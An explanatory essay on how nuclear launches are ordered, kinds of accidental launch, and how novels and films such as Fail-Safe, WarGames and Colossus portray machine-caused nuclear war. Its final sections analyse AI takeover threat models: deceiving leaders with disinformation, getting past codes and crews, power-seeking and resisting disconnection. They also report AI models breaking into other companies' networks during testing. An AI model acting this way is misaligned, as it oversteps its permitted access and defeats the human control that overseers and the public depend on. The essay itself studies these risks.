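# Fiction about computers and nuclear war, and the real risks of automated launch

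## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what goes wrong in the stories

Since the late 1950s, novelists and film-makers have told stories about nuclear wars caused by machines. In some, a computer takes control of the missiles. In others, a component burns out, a stranger dials into a military network, or a weapon retaliates automatically, as its builders intended. Over the same decades, the nuclear powers built real computer systems to warn of attack. These systems gave false warnings, and their software failed in conditions nobody had planned for. Staff trusted their screens too much, and leaders had only minutes to think. The stories may have prepared officials for these dangers or distracted them from them. To judge which, one needs to know something about how a launch works.

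Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the real network of sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that warns of attack and carries launch orders. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American version to 1955, when the United States and Canada began building a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. Around the same time, one of the first computer networks connected early warning with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Warning satellites followed in the 1970s. Each addition was a separate programme, and nobody designed the whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that NC3 has 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

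Cortino and Murphy describe a strict "always/never" requirement for nuclear forces. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, even during an attack, and must never fire without that order or by accident. These two demands conflict. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal crew if the code fails to arrive.

### A US launch, step by step

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, divides the system's work into four jobs: detect and identify an attack, convene the president and senior advisers, send the president's authenticated decision to the forces, and keep control of the surviving forces.

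Machines do most of the detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Later in the missile's flight, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it and reinforce the satellite data. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, points out that such equipment already uses automation and that its replacements will too.

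People at the warning centre check and assess what the sensors report. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, divides the process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. In the first two steps, the system collects sensor reports and combines them with intelligence. In the third, computers show missile, air and space events on automated displays, and staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the information is valid. The fourth depends partly on the judgement of the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organisation, who weighs the sensor data and assesses how likely it is that North America is under attack.

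The department also looks for reports of the same event from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. This is called dual phenomenology. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a condition that the US military must satisfy before it retaliates. The handbook makes a weaker claim, that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment more credibility. That wording does not bar a president from acting on one source.

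The assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference call. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the available attack plans and their consequences. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

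Only the president can order a nuclear launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Many people believe the secretary of defense must confirm the order, but Blair says this is not so. A military aide stays close to the president with a satchel, the "football", which holds the war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for another. By some estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes for all of this in a surprise missile attack.

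To give the order, the president reads out an identifying code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's war room, which has been listening to the conference, checks the code. If it matches, the staff format a launch order and send it simultaneously over several channels, which can include telephone lines, satellites and airborne command posts. Blair describes the message as shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and start time, and includes a code that unlocks the weapons and an authentication code that must match one in the crews' safes. Accounts of the route differ slightly. The Congressional Research Service says Strategic Command implements the order, while Blair says the Pentagon sends it straight to the crews and Strategic Command receives it at the same moment, too late to interfere.

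People must act again at the bottom of the chain, where crews compare the codes and run through a checklist. This takes the underground crews of the Minuteman land-based missiles a little more than a minute. Blair estimates that as many as 400 of these missiles could be out of their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would need about fifteen minutes. If the order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, they would first surface to confirm it. Bombers need about eight hours to reach their launch areas. According to Blair, the war room and its alternates hold all the codes in the launch message. This matters for stories about forged orders, because a match shows the crews only that a command centre sent the message. They assume that the president authorised it.

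The arrangement is fast to allow launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A country that waits may lose many of its silo missiles and command centres, which make good targets. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the United States keeps its weapons ready for launch on warning, but no rule obliges the president to use it. The president can also "ride out" the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive.

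Computers sense, sort, display, encrypt and transmit, while people judge the warning, choose the response, authenticate it and carry it out. The rule that a person must make or approve the decision to use nuclear weapons is called "human in the loop". Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government, writes that US policy now prevents officials from handing the decision to a machine, and that President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle in 2024. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds the nuclear-armed states to this principle.

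### How far Russia and China differ

The Russian sequence is similar in outline. Satellites and radars produce a "missile attack" signal, which passes to the command posts of the air defence forces and the General Staff. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter that relies on a few unclassified reports, says that duty officers assess the signal's credibility. It also describes a probable exception, in which the signal may go to the highest levels automatically, without the officers' confirmation, if the indications of attack exceed a certain number. The signal activates Kazbek, a communications network that links the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The president can then issue a "preliminary command", which connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass down it. Launching missiles requires that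 separate order.

Soviet designers made it impossible for the leader to issue a launch order unless the warning system had produced its signal, a restraint the American sequence lacks. For a first strike, with no enemy missiles in the air, staff would have had to generate the signal by hand on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister, so one person could not start a war alone. It is less certain how much of this holds today. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* lists the same three officials as holders of the codes and calls it unclear whether all three must take part. Russian Life (2025) says the other two must confirm. The Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin’s constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* emphasizes that Russian law and doctrine give the president the final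 word.

The sources also disagree about launch on warning. The chapter describes it as a main option of Soviet planning, but the writer revisits that passage in a 2019 post on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The post draws on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov objected that the book had borrowed American categories. He said Soviet planners distinguished a strike before any warhead landed, a strike after the first explosions but still under attack, and a strike after the attack was over. They relied on the third, added the second in the early 1980s, and never relied on the first. They used the warning time to prepare their forces, but the order to fire had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Khromov's position makes this strong evidence, but it is one man's account. According to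 the blog, outsiders do not really know whether Russia would launch on warning now.

The Soviet system Perimeter could transmit launch orders by rocket if other communication links failed. Its designers considered a fully automatic mode, but by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed one.

China's procedure is the least publicly known. A US Air Force think tank concluded that Xi Jinping holds ultimate launch authority and that the Communist Party's Central Military Commission is the responsible body (Washington Times, 2024). Beyond that, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the protocol largely unknown. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* describes a long-standing preference for strict central control, even if it makes the missiles somewhat less likely to survive, and a plan to absorb an attack before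 retaliating.

That plan is changing. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* says China is probably making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. Large radars can then corroborate the alert. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, though they admit they cannot be very confident. Their evidence is published research rather than procedure, and in it Chinese military researchers write mostly about merging data from different sensors into one quick verdict. Richter and Tom also think it unlikely that China would keep a system that retaliates automatically.

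### Four launches that nobody should want

The term "accidental nuclear war" covers several kinds of events, which differ in who, if anyone, orders the launch and whether that person has the authority to do so.

- A technical fault fires a weapon. No one orders anything. Example: a short circuit ignites a missile in its silo.
- An unauthorised launch is one that someone without the authority to order it brings about. Example: a bomber commander who wants a war sends the crews a false attack order.
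- A mistaken launch is one that the proper authorities order in the wrong belief that they are under attack. Example: a president retaliates against two hundred incoming missiles that exist only in a faulty computer.
- A delegated launch is one that people have deliberately let a machine order or trigger under set conditions, and it can fire wrongly. Example: leaders set a system to retaliate if it registers explosions and loses contact with the capital, and an earthquake meets both conditions.

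A false warning, a report of an attack that is not happening, is not on the list because it is not itself a launch, though it can lead to one. A failure path is the sequence of technical and human events from a first fault to a launch. Most failure paths contain several points at which somebody could stop the sequence.

A safeguard that works against one of these events can be useless against another. Since the 1960s US weapons have had coded locks called permissive action links, which Dumbacher lists among the protections against unauthorised use. The locks do not stop a mistaken launch, because the order comes from the real president and the codes are valid. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating guards against responding to an attack that is not happening, but it offers little protection against a crew that has found a way round the chain of command.

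In a machine takeover, a computer system gains control of weapons against the wishes of the people who built or run it. This counts as unauthorised launch because the machine has no authority to launch the weapons.

### Eight stories

In *The Causes of Nuclear War*, a chapter from a survey of atomic war in fiction, Brians finds that most fictional nuclear wars begin by accident or for no stated reason. Computer malfunctions start fewer of them than one might expect. Defence computers so intelligent that they take control of humanity are more common. Automatic retaliation appears early, in Mordecai Roshwald's novel *Level 7* (1959), where one side starts a war by accident and the other side's machines carry it on. The eight works in the table are among the best known, and together they include every kind of unwanted launch.

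| Story | What fails first | Who or what decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Alert* (novel, 1958) | A US general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own initiative | The general, while both governments try to stop the bombers | The last bomber fails to destroy its target, and luck prevents a world war |
| *Fail-Safe* (novel 1962, film 1964) | A fault in a US command machine sends an attack signal to one group of bombers | The crews obey the signal; the president then settles the price with the Soviet leader | US bombs destroy Moscow, and the president has a US aircraft destroy New York in exchange |
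| *Dr. Strangelove* (film, 1964) | A deranged US general orders an attack | The general, and then an automatic Soviet "doomsday machine" | One bomber gets through and the machine goes off |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | The US government gives a computer sole control of its missiles and cannot take it back | Colossus, joined with its Soviet counterpart | The combined machine rules the world under threat of its missiles |
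| *WarGames* (film, 1983) | A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what looks like a game | The computer, WOPR, while officers decide whether to believe their screens | The computer finds that no strategy wins and stops |
| *The Terminator* (film, 1984) | A defence computer network, Skynet, begins to treat all people as a threat | Skynet | In the future that the film foretells, nuclear war kills most of humanity; in its present, the war is still to come |
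| *Mission: Impossible - The Final Reckoning* (film, 2025) | An artificial intelligence, the Entity, breaks into the arsenals of the nuclear powers one after another | The Entity, while the US president considers striking first | Agents trap the Entity before it can fire the missiles |
| *A House of Dynamite* (film, 2025) | Sensors pick up one missile on its way to the United States but not who fired it; interceptors then miss | The US president | The film stops before the audience learns the decision |

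In *Red Alert*, a general launches an unauthorised attack on the Soviet Union because he believes almost any sacrifice is justified to destroy it. He does not know that the Soviets have secretly built a device that will wipe out the world if anyone attacks them. *Dr. Strangelove*, which Stanley Kubrick made from the novel, keeps the unauthorised launch and lets the device fire. General Jack D. Ripper sends the bombers using a contingency plan meant for when the leadership is dead. The president's staff eventually recall most of them, but one has a damaged radio and flies on. The ending therefore adds a mistaken delegated launch, because the doomsday machine, working as its builders intended, responds to an attack that the American government is trying to stop.

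*Fail-Safe* comes closest to showing an attack caused by a technical fault. When an unidentified object appears on US screens, bombers fly to holding points, where they will turn back unless they receive an attack order. The object proves to be an off-course airliner, and the false warning does no harm by itself. But according to Time's plot summary, a blown condenser then causes one squadron to receive codes that match its own, and it flies on to Moscow. Brians instead blames Soviet jamming of American radio. Both explanations fit the novel, because the jamming cuts off the crews when a voice message could have corrected the error. The crews follow their training in responding to a signal that no one meant to send.

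In *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, people delegate control of the weapons to a machine, which then takes over, and the result is an unauthorised launch. In *Colossus* the government hands over the missiles on purpose, to take human error out of deterrence. The computer finds a Soviet equal, Guardian, and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other country. Later, when technicians secretly try to disarm the weapons, the combined machine detonates two of them in their silos. *The Terminator* gives the same history in a few lines of dialogue, in which people trusted a new defence network to run everything and it decided on extermination in a microsecond. The Entity in *The Final Reckoning* hacks into the arsenals, so the launch it threatens is unauthorised from the start. The president's alternative is a first strike on the other nuclear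 powers before the Entity can use their weapons. That would fit none of the four events, because she would be giving a lawful order knowing that no missile was yet in the air.

In *WarGames*, a mistaken launch nearly happens, and then an unauthorised one. The film opens with an exercise in which some missile crews do not turn their keys, so officials replace the crews with a computer called WOPR. When a boy starts a game on WOPR, its simulated Soviet attack fills the warning centre's displays and the commander comes close to a mistaken launch. He waits, people at the bases shown as destroyed answer the telephone, and the danger seems over. WOPR then starts searching for the launch codes so that it can finish the game with an unauthorised launch of real missiles. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself until it runs out of ways to win.

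It is harder to say what goes wrong in *A House of Dynamite*. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, summarises it as the 18 minutes before a single missile of unknown origin reaches the United States, told from three points of view. Every code is genuine and no machine acts against its instructions. The film treats the missile as real, so retaliation would not rest on a false warning, but it could easily hit a country that had fired nothing. The head of Strategic Command urges the president to strike all the potential enemies at once, on the theory that the missile is the start of a larger coordinated attack. If it is not, an order given for that reason would be a mistaken launch.

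## What it takes for a story to clarify or distort a risk

Within a few years of *Red Alert*, critics were arguing about whether such stories did any good. Some judged a novel by its account of how leaders think in a crisis, and others by its account of the equipment.

### Accidents and decisions

Thomas Schelling reviewed three novels about nuclear war in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He was a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He complained that novelists had been more explicit in public than the analysts about how a war might start.

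Nevil Shute and Pat Frank put little effort into explaining how their fictional wars start. Shute's *On the Beach* opens after the war and looks back on a muddle in which Albania bombs Naples, someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and the Americans hit Russia by mistake. In Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, a Middle East crisis and a stray rocket help bring on the war. By contrast, Schelling wrote that Peter George's *Red Alert* "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He did not think it was accurate, and supposed that George had invented the crucial details of how Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers, controlled its forces. He admired the book as one admires a good mystery, because George had made the general's problem hard and then solved it.

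Schelling thought the climax, in which two governments bargain while the bombers fly on, deserved the most attention. He found the details less plausible there, but he knew of no other study of that stage. What, apart from luck, determines whether a false alarm leads to war?

Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, so governments have to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. He found it hard to imagine anyone starting a full-scale war over a false alarm unless there was a great advantage in striking first. A leader who loses nothing by waiting an hour can wait for better evidence, but one who may lose the whole retaliatory force has to weigh starting a war now against a worse one that the enemy may be about to start.

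An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a country would lose 50 million people in a war it started and 100 million in a war the enemy started. Striking first then minimises its own expected deaths if its leaders think an enemy attack is more than 50% likely. If it would lose 95 million by striking first, they would have to be more than 95% sure. Each side also knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both another reason to expect an attack.

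Schelling therefore distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. His example was airborne alert, the practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air. He granted for the sake of argument that this caused more accidents than keeping them on the ground. But a government with bombers safely aloft has less reason to act on an ambiguous warning, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to panic. He favoured forces that could survive a surprise attack for the same reason. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) recounts that nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris. Neither crash started a war, which is consistent with Schelling's distinction, but two crashes cannot show that the flights made war less likely.

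His claim about decisions works best for a mistaken launch and less well for a delegated one, such as the automatic retaliation in *Level 7*. The leaders of the retaliating side decided when they installed the machines, so nobody on that side decides anything at the time of the launch. The claim still holds if that earlier choice counts as the decision, but then the remedy is to refuse to build the machine, because more time and better information in the crisis will not help.

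Schelling's review also contributed to the making of *Dr. Strangelove*. According to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick*, Stanley Kubrick read a reprint of the review in a London newspaper and contacted George. The two then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other nuclear theorists. George's 1958 plot relied on bombers, and it had become harder to believe because long-range missiles were now the main weapon. Schelling recalled, "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started." They concluded that the war could not start without "somebody crazy in the Air Force".

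### The attack on *Fail-Safe*

Kirkus Reviews gives the release date of *Fail-Safe* as 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The novel sold 280,000 copies while still climbing the bestseller lists. Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, the political scientists who wrote it, said in their introduction that it was "unfortunately" a true story. They wrote that the accident might not happen in the way they described, but "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur".

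Time replied with a list of fictions and facts. SAC had no "fail-safe machines" like the one whose condenser blows in the novel, and its cockpits had no box to receive the code that the machine sends as a result. Bombers would have flown singly to separate points, not in squadrons. Most importantly, each pilot had to turn back at the fail-safe point unless he received a spoken order to go on, which officers at several levels had to authenticate. If communications failed, the bombers went home. Time concluded that Burdick and Wheeler had completely reversed the fail-safe principle.

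That conclusion goes too far, because crews in the novel also turn back if they hear nothing. But a machine sends them an order that looks genuine, and a rule about silence does not protect against a false order. The series of people and codes between the president and the pilot gave the real bombers that protection. Time had good grounds for saying that no single machine could replace those people and codes.

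Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, expanded a hostile review of the novel into a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. Besides objecting to its treatment of the equipment, he thought the novel exaggerated the risks of defending the West until readers lost sight of a much greater and more immediate danger to the free world. If the resulting hysteria led to defence cuts, he argued, the Communists would harden their position in disarmament talks and wait for frightened Western governments to make concessions. He also resented the novel's portrayal of the government's scientific advisers as greedy monsters. Time's *Potshots at the Pentagon* made a similar complaint about the novel's villain, the defence theorist Groteschele.

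In a February 1964 review of *Dr. Strangelove* for The New York Review of Books, the critic Robert Brustein mocked Hook's book for wasting "closely reasoned, technical argumentation" on "a cheap, best-selling fantasy". He saw no point in checking Kubrick's film, which he thought drew less on verifiable facts than on unconscious terrors. Hook's colleague Kenneth Stern replied in the letters page (Stern and Brustein, 1964) that Hook had wanted to stop readers believing that a bomber might start a war for lack of a safeguard that in fact existed, not to write literary criticism. Brustein answered that he didn't object to Hook correcting such beliefs, but thought the novel too trivial to be the occasion for it. He added that people who weigh every fantasy for its effect on national security are enemies of the imagination.

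Hook (1964) answered that Burdick and Wheeler had offered their book as sober truth, not fantasy, and that many shoddy works have done harm. In his last reply, Brustein said that nobody but Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously. The magazine printed that reply below a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964) deploring the tone of the exchange.

Hook had the stronger argument about *Fail-Safe*, because its introduction cites the laws of probability and readers can fairly check that claim. Brustein's defence suits *Dr. Strangelove*, which Kubrick made as a farce. Brustein was also probably wrong that nobody else cared. Burr recounts that the Air Force produced a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, in 1963 and 1964 to show that no rogue officer could start a nuclear war. Burr thinks the novel and Kubrick's film may have prompted it. The Air Force seems never to have shown the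 documentary to the public, for reasons that remain unclear.

But the people checking the facts could use only what the government had made public. *Time* told its readers that only the president could order an attack. In 1964 an expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies called the events of *Dr. Strangelove* "impossible on a dozen counts" (Bunk, 2014). In *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, Burr (2001) published documents showing that President Eisenhower had given several top commanders, including the head of SAC, advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The permission applied if an enemy attacked the United States or a major American force and the commander could not reach the president. Hardly anyone outside government knew of it until the early 1980s. It would not have covered the general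 in *Dr. Strangelove*, who had no attack to respond to, but the contingency plan he abuses had a real, secret counterpart.

### Do the laws of probability make war certain?

Burdick and Wheeler's claim about probability does not depend on the condenser in their novel *Fail-Safe*. Let *p* be the chance of an accidental nuclear war in any one year. If *p* stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without such a war is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For any *p* above zero, this chance approaches 100% as the number of years grows.

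Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that "the probability of a nuclear war" makes no sense without a time period. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty". For war to be even 99% likely within ten years, the annual risk would have to be about 37%, and that figure can't be derived from the laws of probability alone.

The yearly risk need not stay constant. If it is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total risk over all time is about 18%. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) cites an example with a faster decline from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, the total is about 5%.

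| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every ten years | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The risk also has to keep falling fast enough. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues proved in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that if the risk falls at a constant rate, the probability of eventual war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the rate of reduction itself steadily shrinks, that probability goes to 1.

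So the argument depends on the premise that the yearly risk will not keep falling. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* includes this premise in a single bracketed word, "nondecreasing". This claim about governments and machines needs evidence. Burdick and Wheeler offered a reason for it when they said experts substantially agreed that the chance of accidental war rises as the defence system grows more complex. In their 1962 essay *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller expected the probability to multiply as fast as the weapons did, though they said nobody could quantify it. If they were right, the conclusion follows.

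The main reason to doubt the premise is that people respond to danger. The Strategist argues that the risk was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the missile crisis of 1962. Officials also believe they can change the odds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a history of that crisis in which Kennedy's advisers argued over how each course of action would alter the probability of war. Hellman, who considers the present risk far too high, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that major events would change it appreciably over a long enough period. None of this shows that the risk is falling, since leaders can also raise it. The claim therefore holds only as a conditional warning that war will come eventually if nobody keeps reducing the risk.

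Schelling's distinction weakens the claim further, because Burdick and Wheeler could be right that accidents are certain and still be wrong about war. The yearly risk depends on how many serious alarms occur and how likely each one is to lead to a decision for war. Five alarms a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of leading to war, make a yearly risk of about 1%. More complicated machines may well produce more alarms, but each alarm is less dangerous when leaders can safely wait.

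A newspaper review from July 1963, *How Safe is Fail-Safe?*, complains instead that the plot defies the laws of probability because too many things go wrong in a row. If five independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all five fail only once in 100,000. The criticism is fair, but real safeguards are not always independent. Radio jamming, as in the novel, can defeat several at once. Brians accepts that any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely, but finds it horrifying that one is possible at all. Many unlikely paths to war can also add up to a considerable risk.

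### Four tests

The dispute suggests four questions to ask of a story about nuclear war.

1. Is the first fault possible? Time asked this about the condenser. The answer can change as weapons change, and also as governments release their secrets.
2. Is the failure path right? After the first fault, people and machines should behave roughly as they would in reality, and the story should include the points at which somebody could stop the sequence. Schelling cared most about this.
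3. Does the danger get its proper weight against others? This was Hook's deepest objection. A story can describe a possible event accurately and still mislead if the event is much rarer than the dangers it crowds out. Experts are not immune. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that their estimates may differ simply because different scenarios are prominent in their minds.
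4. Could the audience take from the story a remedy that would work? The film critic Pauline Kael, whom Roberts (2014), in *Seriously Strange*, quotes, complained that artists' warnings about war "never tell us how we are supposed to regain control". A wrong remedy may be worse than none. The leaders in *Fail-Safe* agree to disarm because they have trusted their machines too much, but Schelling warned that a force too small to survive an attack makes both sides jumpier.

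*Fail-Safe* fails the first test but passes most of the second. SAC had neither the machine nor the box in the novel. But on 24 November 1961, eleven months before the novel came out, a key electronic system failed at the centre of the North American defence command. For four minutes the United States seemed to be under attack. SAC alerted all its stations, and crews rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president, according to the New York Times report that Goldstein and Miller quote.

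If that fault replaces the condenser, much of the novel's plot is sound. One failure at the centre sets armed bombers in motion before anyone knows the cause, and a few people have minutes to work out whether they face a breakdown or a war. The real sequence ended there because the crews still needed an attack order and nobody gave one. In the novel, Burdick and Wheeler had to invent a box to get the bombers past that point.

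## A machine that seizes the weapons

Singer (2026) suggests in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that *The Invisible Boy* (1957) was the first film to combine artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons. Such films still shape how people talk about the subject. In the podcast episode *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), the Vox journalist Joshua Keating recalls that several people at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, assured him that they were not building Skynet.

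In a machine takeover, a machine seizes control against the wishes of the people who built or run it. In a delegated launch, the machine does what people set it up to do, and in a plain malfunction, such as the blown condenser in *Fail-Safe*, a part breaks and nothing pursues any aim. Writers often confuse the three. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* groups *Dr. Strangelove* with *The Terminator* and *WarGames* as films in which computers take launch decisions away from the humans who designed them, but the designers of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* wanted it to fire by itself. *Colossus* starts with delegation. The government willingly hands its missiles over to the computer, and the takeover begins when the government wants them back and the computer prevents it.

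People can also lose control of nuclear weapons without anyone or anything seizing them. In 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said the most realistic case is that people willingly cede control to AI and believe they still have it. A resulting launch would be mistaken rather than unauthorized, because the proper authorities would have ordered it.

The story of Colossus, Skynet and the Entity depends on four premises:

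- The machine has a path to the launch order.
- It can get past the codes and the crews.
- It has aims of its own and can plan.
- People cannot disconnect it in time.

All four premises have to be true. If each independently had a 10% chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But the premises are probably linked, since a system that plans well should also be better at breaking in and at avoiding disconnection. If the planning premise has a 10% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance once it holds, the chance of all four is about 1 in 80. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on one's view of planning.

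### A path to the launch order

Colossus and Skynet have this path because governments gave it to them. No nuclear power appears to have given it to a modern AI system. Several former heads of Strategic Command told Keating firmly that they want to keep a human in the loop, and Singer notes that the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for the same. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

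AI is nevertheless moving into the work around the launch decision, including threat identification and "decision support", which means preparing information and options for commanders, Keating told Anderson and colleagues. Outsiders don't know exactly where it is in use, according to *How AI might actually start a nuclear war* (2025). Futurism repeats a remark by Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3.

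These uses mostly supply information to leaders and don't transmit orders to missiles, so a hostile system working in them would be far better placed to mislead a president than to launch a weapon.

### Codes and crews

In *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, people give the machine control of nuclear weapons. WOPR replaces the missile crews after some refused to turn their keys, and Skynet's builders put it in charge of the whole arsenal. Getting the weapons is harder for the Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films, because it has to break into one country's arsenal after another.

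In the real American system, a machine would have to forge a convincing order or bypass both the war room and the crews. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that AI could improve cybersecurity but also call it a potent tool for undermining defences and a possible new threat to command and control. Nobody can tell from public information whether AI could defeat these particular systems.

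A machine could avoid the problem by deceiving the people who hold the codes. The research institute RAND considered this possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). RAND distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders that a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data or signals. If either kind worked, it would cause a mistaken launch, which coded locks cannot stop.

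Deceiving a president is still difficult, because false sensor data would have to survive the voice checks with the radar sites and the search for a second, independent source. Persuading a president by message involves fewer technical barriers. Singer reports that US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. This is evidence that leaders of nuclear powers can be fooled, but it does not show that anyone could talk them into a nuclear strike.

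### Aims and plans

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during routine internal testing. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch. Nobody had directed the models to those networks, and OpenAI's model was trying to complete a task its engineers had set.

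The incidents matter here because the models took a harmful step outside the company testing them, which their developers had not expected. They are weaker evidence of "aims of its own", because a model that breaks into a server to finish an assigned task has not adopted a new purpose, let alone one involving missiles.

But a machine might take over while still pursuing its original purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that more resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve many different objectives, so it might seek them even if it didn't value them for themselves. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention. *Colossus* follows this logic better than most films do. In the film, the builders want a computer that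 will prevent war, and it decides to do so by ruling the world.

The premise can therefore require less than it seems to. It needs only a machine that will pursue an aim, possibly one that people gave it, by means they would forbid. The break-ins are real, small-scale examples of this, but they don't show whether any system would come to treat nuclear weapons as a useful means.

### Disconnecting the machine

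In *Colossus*, cutting the link between the computers only makes matters worse. After the first disclosures in 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed a law requiring an emergency "kill switch" for real AI systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a simple off switch would be enough. The obstacles they list include that a system may be distributed and that people may depend on it or fail to detect the danger. For nuclear weapons, detection is probably the hardest of these. Minuteman missiles can leave their silos within about five minutes of an order, so a switch is useless unless somebody has a reason to press it beforehand.

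They describe the wider problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the equation can't produce a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate. An unchanged gap may already be unsafe.

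The films mostly ignore the machine's need for electricity, data centres and people to maintain them. A nuclear war would destroy much of this, so unless the machine could manage without people, a system that planned well would have good reason to threaten, as Colossus does, rather than fire.

### RAND's study of extinction

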